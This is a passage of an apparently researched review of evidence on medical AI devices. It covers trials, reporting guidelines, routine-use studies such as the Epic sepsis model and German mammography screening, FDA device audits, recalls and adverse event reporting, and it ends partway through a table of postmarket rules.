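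The largest trial in the review, in British practices with more than 1.5 million patients, found no increase in heart failure diagnoses from training staff to use AI stethoscopes. The rate of new diagnoses was 0.94 times that in the comparison practices, and the difference was not statistically significant. An accurate device does not help if staff rarely use it or if its alerts do not lead to further tests, and the results of a trial like this reflect both problems. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* concludes that AI clearly changes what clinicians do, but there is much less evidence that it benefits patients. It calls for trials large enough to measure deaths.

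Products on the market have even less evidence of this kind. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and three of those trials measured outcomes such as deaths or serious illness. In radiology, only 3 of 1,059 devices had a registered trial. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers relied on trial links in FDA summaries and automated searches for product names, which can miss trials that universities ran after clearance.

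### What the guidelines for trials ask

Three sets of guidelines cover successive stages of testing AI in live care. All three concern what researchers should report, so a study can follow them fully and still be poorly designed.

DECIDE-AI covers small early studies, in which clinicians use a system on real patients for the first time. Researchers who follow it describe who the users were, how they interacted with the system, how often they followed its advice, what went wrong, and what the developers changed during the study. For example, by watching clinicians during the first month of AI Consult, Penda's staff found that responses arrived too late to be useful when many people used the tool at once. Engineers then cut the average delay to under three seconds. A large trial before this change would have evaluated the tool with a fault that was easy to fix.

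SPIRIT-AI lists what researchers should state in a trial's protocol, the plan they write before the trial: the software version, how they will select input data and handle poor-quality data, the skills users need, and how they will analyse the software's errors. CONSORT-AI has 14 AI-specific items that cover much the same information in the final report. Readers can compare the protocol and the report to see whether researchers changed their plans after seeing results. In the retinal study, for example, sensitivity depends on how the researchers treat people with unusable photographs, so they should decide this before they know how many of those people have the disease.

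Many researchers have ignored the guidelines. Han and colleagues found that only 12 of the 63 trials published since the start of 2021 cited CONSORT-AI, which came out in 2020. An earlier review of 41 trials, summarised in Harvard AIM's *AI in randomized clinical trials*, found none that met every item, although some of those trials may have predated the guideline. Ong and colleagues rated adherence in the cardiovascular trials as moderate.

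### Whether to demand trials

The main objection to requiring randomised trials is that they are slow and expensive and test a product its maker will soon replace. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. By then, the software it tested, Transpara version 1.7, had a successor. The Kenyan trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time.

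Companies also have little financial reason to run trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that investors reward start-ups more for getting FDA clearance than for proving clinical benefit, and that insurers often pay for cleared devices regardless of the evidence on outcomes. A company that pays for a trial also risks a negative result, a risk its competitors avoid by not running one.

However, a trial of an older version can still be informative, because researchers can run the new version on stored scans and check whether it behaves like the one in the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Under MASAI's rules, more of those cancers would get two readers.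 Both versions gave the highest score to about 45% of interval cancers, so the update did not help with the cancers that radiologists had missed. This suggests that MASAI's findings would still hold, though a study of stored scans cannot test whether radiologists would come to trust the newer version too much.

Trials can also be faster and cheaper than the objection implies. The Kenyan researchers enrolled their patients in 12 weeks by using the clinics' existing record system, and running the model cost about four US cents per patient. Accuracy studies can also be quick. After the maker of the retinal system adapted it to a cheaper handheld camera, it completed enrolment for a new prospective study at eight clinics in nine months, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*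 (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a rival system, with more than 1,200 patients in total.

Supporters of a tool can dismiss any negative trial by saying that the next model will do better. They may be right, especially about language models, which have improved quickly since 2025, but they can repeat this after every trial and defend a product indefinitely without showing that patients benefit. A hospital network could avoid this by continuing to randomise clinicians or patients each time it installs a new version, and comparing outcomes as the data accumulate.

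The case for a randomised trial is strongest in cancer screening, where the software may replace a human reading and extra findings may lead to unnecessary treatment. For a general assistant such as AI Consult, which covers hundreds of conditions, researchers have not yet agreed on an outcome that would show its benefits in a trial of affordable size.

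## Studies of systems in routine use

Randomised trials take place in clinics that agreed to take part, usually with staff trained by the researchers. Studies of routine use examine software already in use in ordinary hospitals. They can cover many more patients, and they reveal practical problems such as a slow internet connection. However, most have no randomly chosen comparison group, so a difference between patients seen with and without the software may have some other cause.

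US breast screening shows why such studies are needed. In 1998 the FDA first approved computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, was paying for it by 2002, and radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms in 2008, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. But a study of community clinics from 1998 to 2002 found that radiologists read mammograms less accurately with CAD, and a 2011 study found that it led to more recalls without higher sensitivity. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* describes one of the largest comparisons, which covered 271 radiologists and 323,973 women and found no gain in accuracy. Even so, more than 92% of US digital mammography facilities had CAD by 2016, according to *How well do practicing radiologists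 interpret the results of CAD technology*.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes for diabetic eye disease each year, but the country has about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to the news site Fudzilla. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared Google's deep learning system for grading retinal photographs with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's screening programme. All the photographs were clear enough to grade.

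Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. Without the software, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes, made a first assessment and sent the pictures to an eye specialist, whose answer could take weeks. The researchers found that nurses varied in how well they could judge the photographs. The software was meant to give an answer during the visit.

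In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. One cause was that few clinics had a room that staff could darken. Pupils widen in the dark, which lets the camera capture more of the retina. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist, often at another site on another day. Nurses objected when they could see nothing wrong in the picture, because the patient might lose a day's work for the trip. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

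The software ran on remote servers, so clinics had to upload each photograph, which could take more than a minute. One clinic lost its internet connection for two hours and screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

Rejecting a blurred photograph is a sensible precaution, since a guess could miss disease that threatens someone's sight. How much a rejection affects the patient depends on what happens next. In the trial of the retinal system IDx-DR, staff could widen the pupils with drops and try again, and only 4% of participants ended up without a usable result. That is a percentage of participants, while the Thai figure is a percentage of photographs, so the two are not directly comparable, but the drops and repeated attempts probably explain part of the gap.

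Beede and colleagues did not set out to measure accuracy, and the system may have correctly graded nearly every photograph it accepted. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a prospective study of 7,651 patients in the Thai programme, in which the software was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatens sight. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients for eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable photographs, and a screening programme has to find appointments for all of them, however accurate the software is.

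### The Epic sepsis alert

The sepsis model in Epic's record system scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it before University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

"External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients" (Wong et al., 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 past hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. Doctors had already treated many of these patients with antibiotics in time. The model identified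 only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic relied on billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted. A model can do well on that definition by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects an infection. Later work supports this explanation. When researchers used only data from before any tests or treatment, the model did no better than chance, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

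Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients. The company told Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that doctors and ward nurses would want a higher threshold and that each health system has to choose its own. It added that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. It also denied that the model was secret, saying in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short* that customers can see the full formula. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients that linked the system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths.

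The point about the 183 patients is fair, because an alert that finds them could be worth having if a hospital has the staff to check 38 patients for each one it finds. The point about the threshold is weaker. Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic recommended and missed two-thirds of the cases, and a higher one would have missed more. A different threshold also wouldn't have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with more than 900,000 patients and calculated an AUC of 0.65.

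Epic released a revised sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the new model's ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. To compare alerts, the researchers found the score at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each system.

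| Health system | AUC | Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | Patients flagged per 1,000 | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | About 190 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | About 150 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | About 80 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | About 50 | 20% |

The figures for patients flagged are calculated from the sensitivity, specificity and sepsis rates in the study. At the same sensitivity, the model would give Michigan's staff almost four times as many patients to check as MetroHealth's. The difference arises because Michigan treats more complex patients, and more of them develop sepsis during their stay, when it is harder to predict.

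The true accuracy may be a little lower than these figures because the alerts were live. An alert can prompt orders for antibiotics and cultures, and Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from those orders. They did not measure whether the alerts reduced deaths. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

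### When the patients change

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on, and it can arise when a hospital buys a model developed elsewhere. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that Epic's old sepsis model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

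It can also arise over time, in a hospital where the model used to work. COVID-19 changed the inputs to an unchanged sepsis model by giving patients fevers, fast breathing and abnormal blood tests, which also occur in sepsis. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that the daily number of alerts rose by 43% when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients after cancelling planned operations. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled. The researchers did not check how many alerts were right. Some of the extra ones were probably justified, since severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But nurses who had learned how seriously to take an alert in February could not assume that it meant the same thing in April.

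The AUC of Epic's sepsis model fell from at least 0.76 in Epic's analysis to 0.63 in Michigan's, but dataset shift explains only part of the fall because the two analyses also defined sepsis differently. A hospital that sees its own figures fall faces the same uncertainty about the cause, so it needs to check whether its patients, its equipment or the way staff record diagnoses has changed before it retrains the model.

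### German mammography screening

German breast screening normally requires two radiologists to read each mammogram. The PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Its authors include employees of Vara, which makes the AI software.

Vara's software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal in the radiologist's list and provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. For these, the radiologist first read the mammogram without help. If they judged it clear, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. This order makes radiologists less likely to simply adopt the software's assessment.

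For each examination, each radiologist chose whether to use Vara's viewer or the usual one, so women were not assigned to the software at random. A woman counted in the AI group if either of her two readers used Vara's viewer. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to the usual viewer for the rest. The researchers learned of this from radiologists during the study and had to change their analysis plan.

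They then weighted the data to compare examinations that had the same tag and had been read by the same groups of radiologists, and this weighting made a large difference.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, simple count | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, simple count | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

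The AI group had more recalls in the simple count but slightly fewer after weighting, and the weighted difference could be due to chance. The direction of the correction is plausible. Radiologists kept the suspicious examinations for the old viewer, so the comparison group had more cancers to find, which would make the software look less useful than it was. Groups of radiologists who recalled many women also probably used the software more. The main result was 17.6% more cancers found in the AI group (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). When the researchers checked their method by repeating the analysis with a sham intervention, the difference shrank to 0.8% (confidence interval −9.9% to 11.6%), an interval too wide to exclude a moderate bias.

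The safety net provides more direct evidence. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, and 204 of the women involved had cancer. But radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal. They spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations with that tag and 67 on the others, so they may have missed some cancers in the tagged group that a longer look would have caught.

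Finding more cancers raises the same question in PRAIM as in the Swedish MASAI trial. Cancers confined to the milk ducts accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, and the rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The study had no results yet on cancers that appeared between screenings. PRAIM does show that radiologists at a dozen ordinary sites, with mammography machines from five manufacturers, could use the software without recalling noticeably more women, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial for how much the software itself added.

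### Polish doctors without the software

Doctors may also change how they work once they have used AI for a while. At the end of 2021, four Polish endoscopy centres introduced software that marks polyps during colonoscopy, as part of a trial in which the date decided whether it was on or off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were specialists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

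In one study of colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced at their clinics and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the software's marks become less attentive without them. If they are right, some doctors in the comparison groups of colonoscopy trials may have been performing below their usual standard, which could partly explain why AI found more polyps in those trials.

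Several facts count against reading the result as a loss of skill:

- The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, though they might change their habits.
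- Patients differed between the periods, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.
- The drop was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues accept that unusually good results may simply have returned to normal.
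- With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it before. Something other than the doctors' unaided skill may have changed, such as the patients or the pace of work.

The Polish team designed the study to generate hypotheses, according to its reply to letters about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which was published alongside a comment by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

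A Norwegian trial has since tested this more directly. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software but kept no significant gain afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp ran from 24% lower to 12% higher. That is consistent with a modest loss of skill but not with one as large as the 31% reduction in the Polish study, although the two teams counted different kinds of polyp.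 The Norwegian trial had a better design and should carry more weight, but most of its doctors used the software for only about a hundred procedures, and neither study shows the effect of using it for years.

### What a hospital has to do beyond a laboratory test

Each case shows that a hospital has to do some work itself, whatever evidence the maker supplies. Most of these steps would be worth taking even if hospitals had no legal duties.

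1. Local validation comes first, and for this the hospital needs diagnoses it trusts. Michigan's researchers learned more from their 38,455 stays than Epic's figures could have told them, because they used a stricter definition of sepsis and left out scores from after doctors had acted.

2. The hospital chooses a threshold for its own patients and staff. At 60% sensitivity, a hospital like Michigan's with 100 new patients a day would have about 19 flagged patients a day, of whom two or three had sepsis. If the staff can check only ten, the hospital has to raise the threshold and accept more missed cases, or find more staff. Copying MetroHealth's threshold of 35 would spare Michigan's nurses many alerts but catch fewer than 60% of cases. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours also reduces the load, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate.

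3. A shadow deployment comes next, so that nobody acts on the output before the hospital has checked it on current patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes how researchers tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 stored mammograms from the British health service and then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting care. The new data differed enough that the software needed a new threshold. Had it gone live with the old one, women would have paid for the mistake with needless recalls or missed cancers. A shadow run is harder when staff already depend on an older tool. For that reason, the four health systems that adopted Epic's new sepsis model could not test both versions silently.

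4. The software has to fit the systems staff already use. Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four views of the breasts together, and marks made in one viewer did not display reliably in another when radiologists met to discuss a case. Some therefore used the old viewer for suspicious mammograms, where they could not see the safety net's alerts.

5. Training should cover what the output means and what to do when there is none. Radiologists in PRAIM had to learn how to interpret the normal tags and the alerts before they could use them. A nurse in a Thai clinic needs to know whether to retake a rejected photograph, widen the patient's pupils or arrange a referral.

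6. Staff need a fallback for when the software is unavailable. A clinic that loses its connection could keep photographing patients and send the pictures later. Epic's new model gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is back, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases began in that gap, so nurses there still need another way to screen. Where staff rely on software every day, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with it switched off to keep up unaided skills. This is cheap insurance even if the Polish result turns out to be wrong.

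7. Monitoring starts on the first day of use. A weekly count of alerts per patient costs little and would have shown the jump when COVID-19 arrived. It would not reveal missed cases, so someone also has to follow up a sample of patients whom the software did not flag. Updates need attention too. Vara's product went through ten during PRAIM, three of which changed the AI models, and a hospital that does not record the version in use cannot tell whether an update caused a change.

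8. The hospital decides in advance what result would make it switch the software off. An outpatient unit at Stanford tried polyp detection software for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without, according to Zhou, and the unit did not continue. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, so a unit with lower detection rates might reasonably have carried on. Without such a rule, software tends to stay in place. Most US mammography facilities still had CAD years after researchers had found that it added little, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

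## What regulators' records show

Trials and studies of routine use cover only a small share of the products that hospitals can buy. For most of the rest, the main public evidence comes from regulators' records, such as lists of authorised devices, summaries of reviews, recall notices and reports of problems. Several teams have searched these records to see how well makers tested their products and how often the products fail.

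### The US list of AI devices

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices. The version of 4 September 2026 has 1,614 entries, and its latest decision dates from 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Of those decisions, 42 date from before 2016 and 335 from 2025. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,230 devices in radiology (76%) and 154 in cardiology. Most devices (1,553, or 96%) went through the 510(k) route, in which a maker compares its product with an older one, while 40 went through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval.

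The FDA's list also includes some products that aren't diagnostic, such as a few implants and software that helps plan procedures. The list is incomplete because the FDA finds devices mainly by looking for AI terms in their public summaries, so it can miss a product whose summary never mentions AI. The FDA also adds some devices late. The list had 950 entries in August 2024, but the current version has 996 decisions from the same period, so researchers who used an older version undercounted the devices.

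### What the public summaries contain

*Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) audits the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 126 of them, the makers had done only retrospective tests. None of the 54 devices that the team rated as high-risk had a prospective study. Only 41 summaries gave the number of test sites, and 12 of those listed only one or two. Sample sizes were missing from 59 summaries, and the median among the rest was 300.

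To show why the number of test sites matters, researchers trained three models to detect a collapsed lung, each on X-rays from a different hospital, and tested all three on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The AUC of the model trained there differed by 0.024 between white and Black patients. For the other two models, the differences were 0.043 and 0.109. A maker that tested its model only at the hospital where it was trained would not have seen these larger gaps.

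In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), Windecker, Baj and colleagues repeated the exercise with 903 devices authorised up to August 2024.

| Public summary reports | Wu and colleagues, 130 devices | Windecker and colleagues, 903 devices |
|---|---|---|
| A prospective study, randomised or not | 4 (3%) | 53 (6%) |
| Results for demographic groups | 17 (13%) | 145 (16%) by sex, 117 (13%) by age |

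The table is weak evidence of a trend, because the teams sorted the studies differently. Wu and colleagues classified every device's tests as prospective or retrospective. Windecker and colleagues left the design blank for 259 of the 505 devices with a clinical performance study, because the summaries did not give it. Only 183 of those 505 summaries reported a sensitivity. Of the summaries for the other 398 devices, 218 stated that the maker had done no clinical performance study, and 180 did not mention one.

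*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 691 devices cleared up to July 2023, found reports of safety risks for only 6.1% of them and published, peer-reviewed results for 39.4%. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* links only 12 devices to peer-reviewed publications. That figure appears to count only papers from registered prospective trials, whereas most published papers on these devices describe retrospective tests. Any quoted share of devices "with published evidence" should therefore specify the kind of evidence.

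All these audits are limited by their reliance on published summaries. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that the summaries "do not include most of the information" that an application may contain. If a summary has no results by age, the maker may never have looked at age, or may have looked and left the results out. The 218 summaries that state that no clinical study was done are firmer evidence, though some of those products may not need one, such as software that only sharpens an image.

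### CE-marked products in Europe

The European market is harder to audit because, as Windecker and colleagues note, the EU has no dedicated public list of AI devices with a CE mark. For most products, notified bodies also do not publish the evidence they examine. Researchers have instead built their own lists and searched for scientific papers about each product.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) looked for peer-reviewed evidence on 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology and found it for 36. Only 18 had a paper that went beyond accuracy, for example by studying whether the software changed doctors' decisions or patients' outcomes. In an update, Antonissen and colleagues (2025) found peer-reviewed evidence for 66% of 173 products and evidence beyond accuracy for 31%. About half of the papers in each review were funded or co-written by the products' makers.

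The improvement is real, but it is weak evidence of how strict European assessment is. A product can have a thorough clinical evaluation in its confidential file but no published paper, or several published papers that tested an older version or patients unlike those a hospital treats.

### Recalls

Recalls could reveal whether poorly tested products fail more often after clearance. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to a delay or loss of function. Another 27 concerned physical or biochemical hazards. Of all the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices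 in general.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with devices that had it (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Lee and colleagues conclude that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures.

Hardware is another possible explanation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the 903 devices from Windecker's audit, of which makers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 12.1% for products that combine software with a physical device and 2.1% for software alone. A maker may recall a scanner because it overheats or has a loose part, and may see no need for a clinical study if the scanner resembles an earlier model. Such products would raise the recall rate of the "no validation"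 group even if their algorithms were no worse. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this.

When Ren and colleagues adjusted for differences between devices, the link between clinical studies and fewer recalls became much weaker. In the raw figures, makers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. For a typical radiology device that includes hardware, the adjusted estimates of recall within a year were 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the second could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 16.8%. Devices whose summaries gave no information about a study had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with one, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52. The team still describes this as a higher risk, because it required only an 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1. A cautious reading is that poorly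 documented devices may be recalled more often, and that nobody has yet separated the effect of testing from the effect of the kind of product.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. However, large companies also tend to sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

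Recalls are also an uneven measure of harm. In the United States the term covers corrections as well as withdrawals, so a maker may recall a product to reword a label. The most common problem in reports and safety notices for the 43 recalled devices in Ren's study was how people used the device (12 devices), followed by the software's operation (11) and its output (10). Better accuracy tests would have done little about the problems with use. Conversely, a maker can fix a serious error in a routine software update without calling it a recall, and Lee's count omits such updates.

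### Adverse event reports

US device makers must tell the FDA when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or when it malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023.

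Two products accounted for 594 of the reports: a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in laboratory samples, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor for home use. Babic and colleagues caution that these products are not necessarily worse than others, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting. The database also does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a rate of reports per use. A platform for monitoring patients' heart signals remotely had only two reports, but both described failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

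None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, so nobody can use them to check whether a model fails mostly at certain hospitals. 32% gave no date. In 73%, the database did not show whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices overall.

The form's categories (death, injury and malfunction) are unreliable as well. Makers filed two reports as deaths, both involving the glucose monitor, but in each the maker either wrote that the death was unrelated to the device or gave no sign that the device was involved. In another report, a patient got a negative result from HeartFlow's analysis of blood flow to the heart, later had serious chest pain, and then learned that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow filed this as an injury but traced the mistake to one of its analysts, not the software.

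The missed diagnosis in the HeartFlow case reached the database because the patient fell ill and a new scan exposed the error. Most misses are less obvious. A report on one patient cannot reveal poor calibration. As Babic and colleagues point out, if software gives a patient an 80% chance of disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can call that a malfunction. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it, and they have no reason to file a report.

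In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform for analysing adverse event reports on all the products it regulates, according to AuntMinnie. The platform may make patterns in the reports easier to find, but it will still miss events that nobody reports.

### One more missed cancer in a hundred

Suppose radiologists in a national programme screen 3 million women a year, using software that marks 90% of cancers on mammograms. If 5 in every 1,000 women have cancer, the software misses 1,500 of 15,000 cancers a year. If its sensitivity then falls to 89%, perhaps because of an update or new scanners in clinics, it misses 1,650. Radiologists will find some of the extra 150 without help, and the other women will be diagnosed late.

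One of those women has a clear result in March and finds a lump the following summer. Her doctor sees a faint shadow on the old mammogram. According to the label, the software misses about 10 cancers in 100, so this miss does not look like a malfunction. The radiologist missed the cancer too, so the hospital may treat it as an ordinary reading error. Nobody involved can tell that the software would have marked the shadow a year earlier. Many other women also find a lump after a clear result each year, for reasons unrelated to the decline.

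A hospital would not notice the change by counting missed cancers. If it screens 20,000 women a year, it sees about 100 cancers, and would expect the software to miss 10 of them before the change and 11 after it. Chance alone commonly moves that number by about three from year to year.

Reliably detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 89% would take about 15,000 cancers from before the change and as many from after it. That is two years of the entire national programme, plus the time it takes for missed cancers to appear. If an update caused the decline, the maker can find it much faster by running both versions on the same stored mammograms. That comparison doesn't help when the software has stayed the same but the scanners or the patients have changed. Detecting that kind of decline takes pooled results from many hospitals, so Babic and colleagues propose quarterly reports from makers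 alongside reports of single events.

A large decline would be easier to notice. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the same hospital would have 30 misses instead of 10, and somebody would probably ask why. Incident reports work reasonably well for sudden, visible faults, such as a crash or an alert that never arrives, but poorly for a small loss of accuracy spread over many patients.

### What critics and the FDA conclude

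Critics take missing validation data in the records to mean that the evidence itself is lacking. James Zou, who worked on the 2021 audit, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that many of the algorithms "weren't evaluated very thoroughly". Sammy Chouffani El Fassi led an analysis of more than 500 devices, about half of which had no reported clinical validation data. Chouffani El Fassi objects that makers advertise FDA authorisation as a mark of credibility although it "does not mean that the devices have been properly evaluated for clinical effectiveness" (Medical Xpress, 2024). Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective studies, or granting clearances that lapse if the maker does not supply confirming data.

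The FDA says every device on its list has met the legal requirements, including a focused review of overall safety and effectiveness. That review covers whether the maker's studies were appropriate to the product's intended use. An earlier version of the list's web page, quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, referred to "appropriate study diversity", but the current version doesn't mention diversity. Makers can legally get a 510(k) without a prospective study.

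Manufacturers mostly argue that requiring more evidence has downsides. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), written for a federation that includes device makers, warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The letter concerns generative AI, but the same argument applies to requiring prospective studies of every product. Makers can also point out that, in the audit of 691 devices, AI products had lower rates of recalls and adverse event reports than other devices cleared through the 510(k) route. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because a missed tumour is harder to notice than a broken pump.

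The FDA's reply is a good answer to the claim that the missing evidence does not exist, but it does not help a hospital choosing between two products when it can find neither one's results for patients over 75. The agency's own draft guidance already asks makers for most of what the auditors could not find. Makers that have done this work could easily publish it. If the FDA required them to, any blanks left in the summaries would show much more clearly which tests nobody had run.

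## Duties after sale, and what surveys of hospitals find

The contents of regulators' records depend on what makers and hospitals must report, and on whether anyone looks for errors that nobody has complained about. The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device reporting rules | Makers, and hospitals for deaths and serious injuries | FDA | In force |
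| EU postmarket rules in the MDR | Makers | National authorities | In force |
| Great Britain's postmarket regulations | Makers | MHRA | In force since 16 June 2025 |
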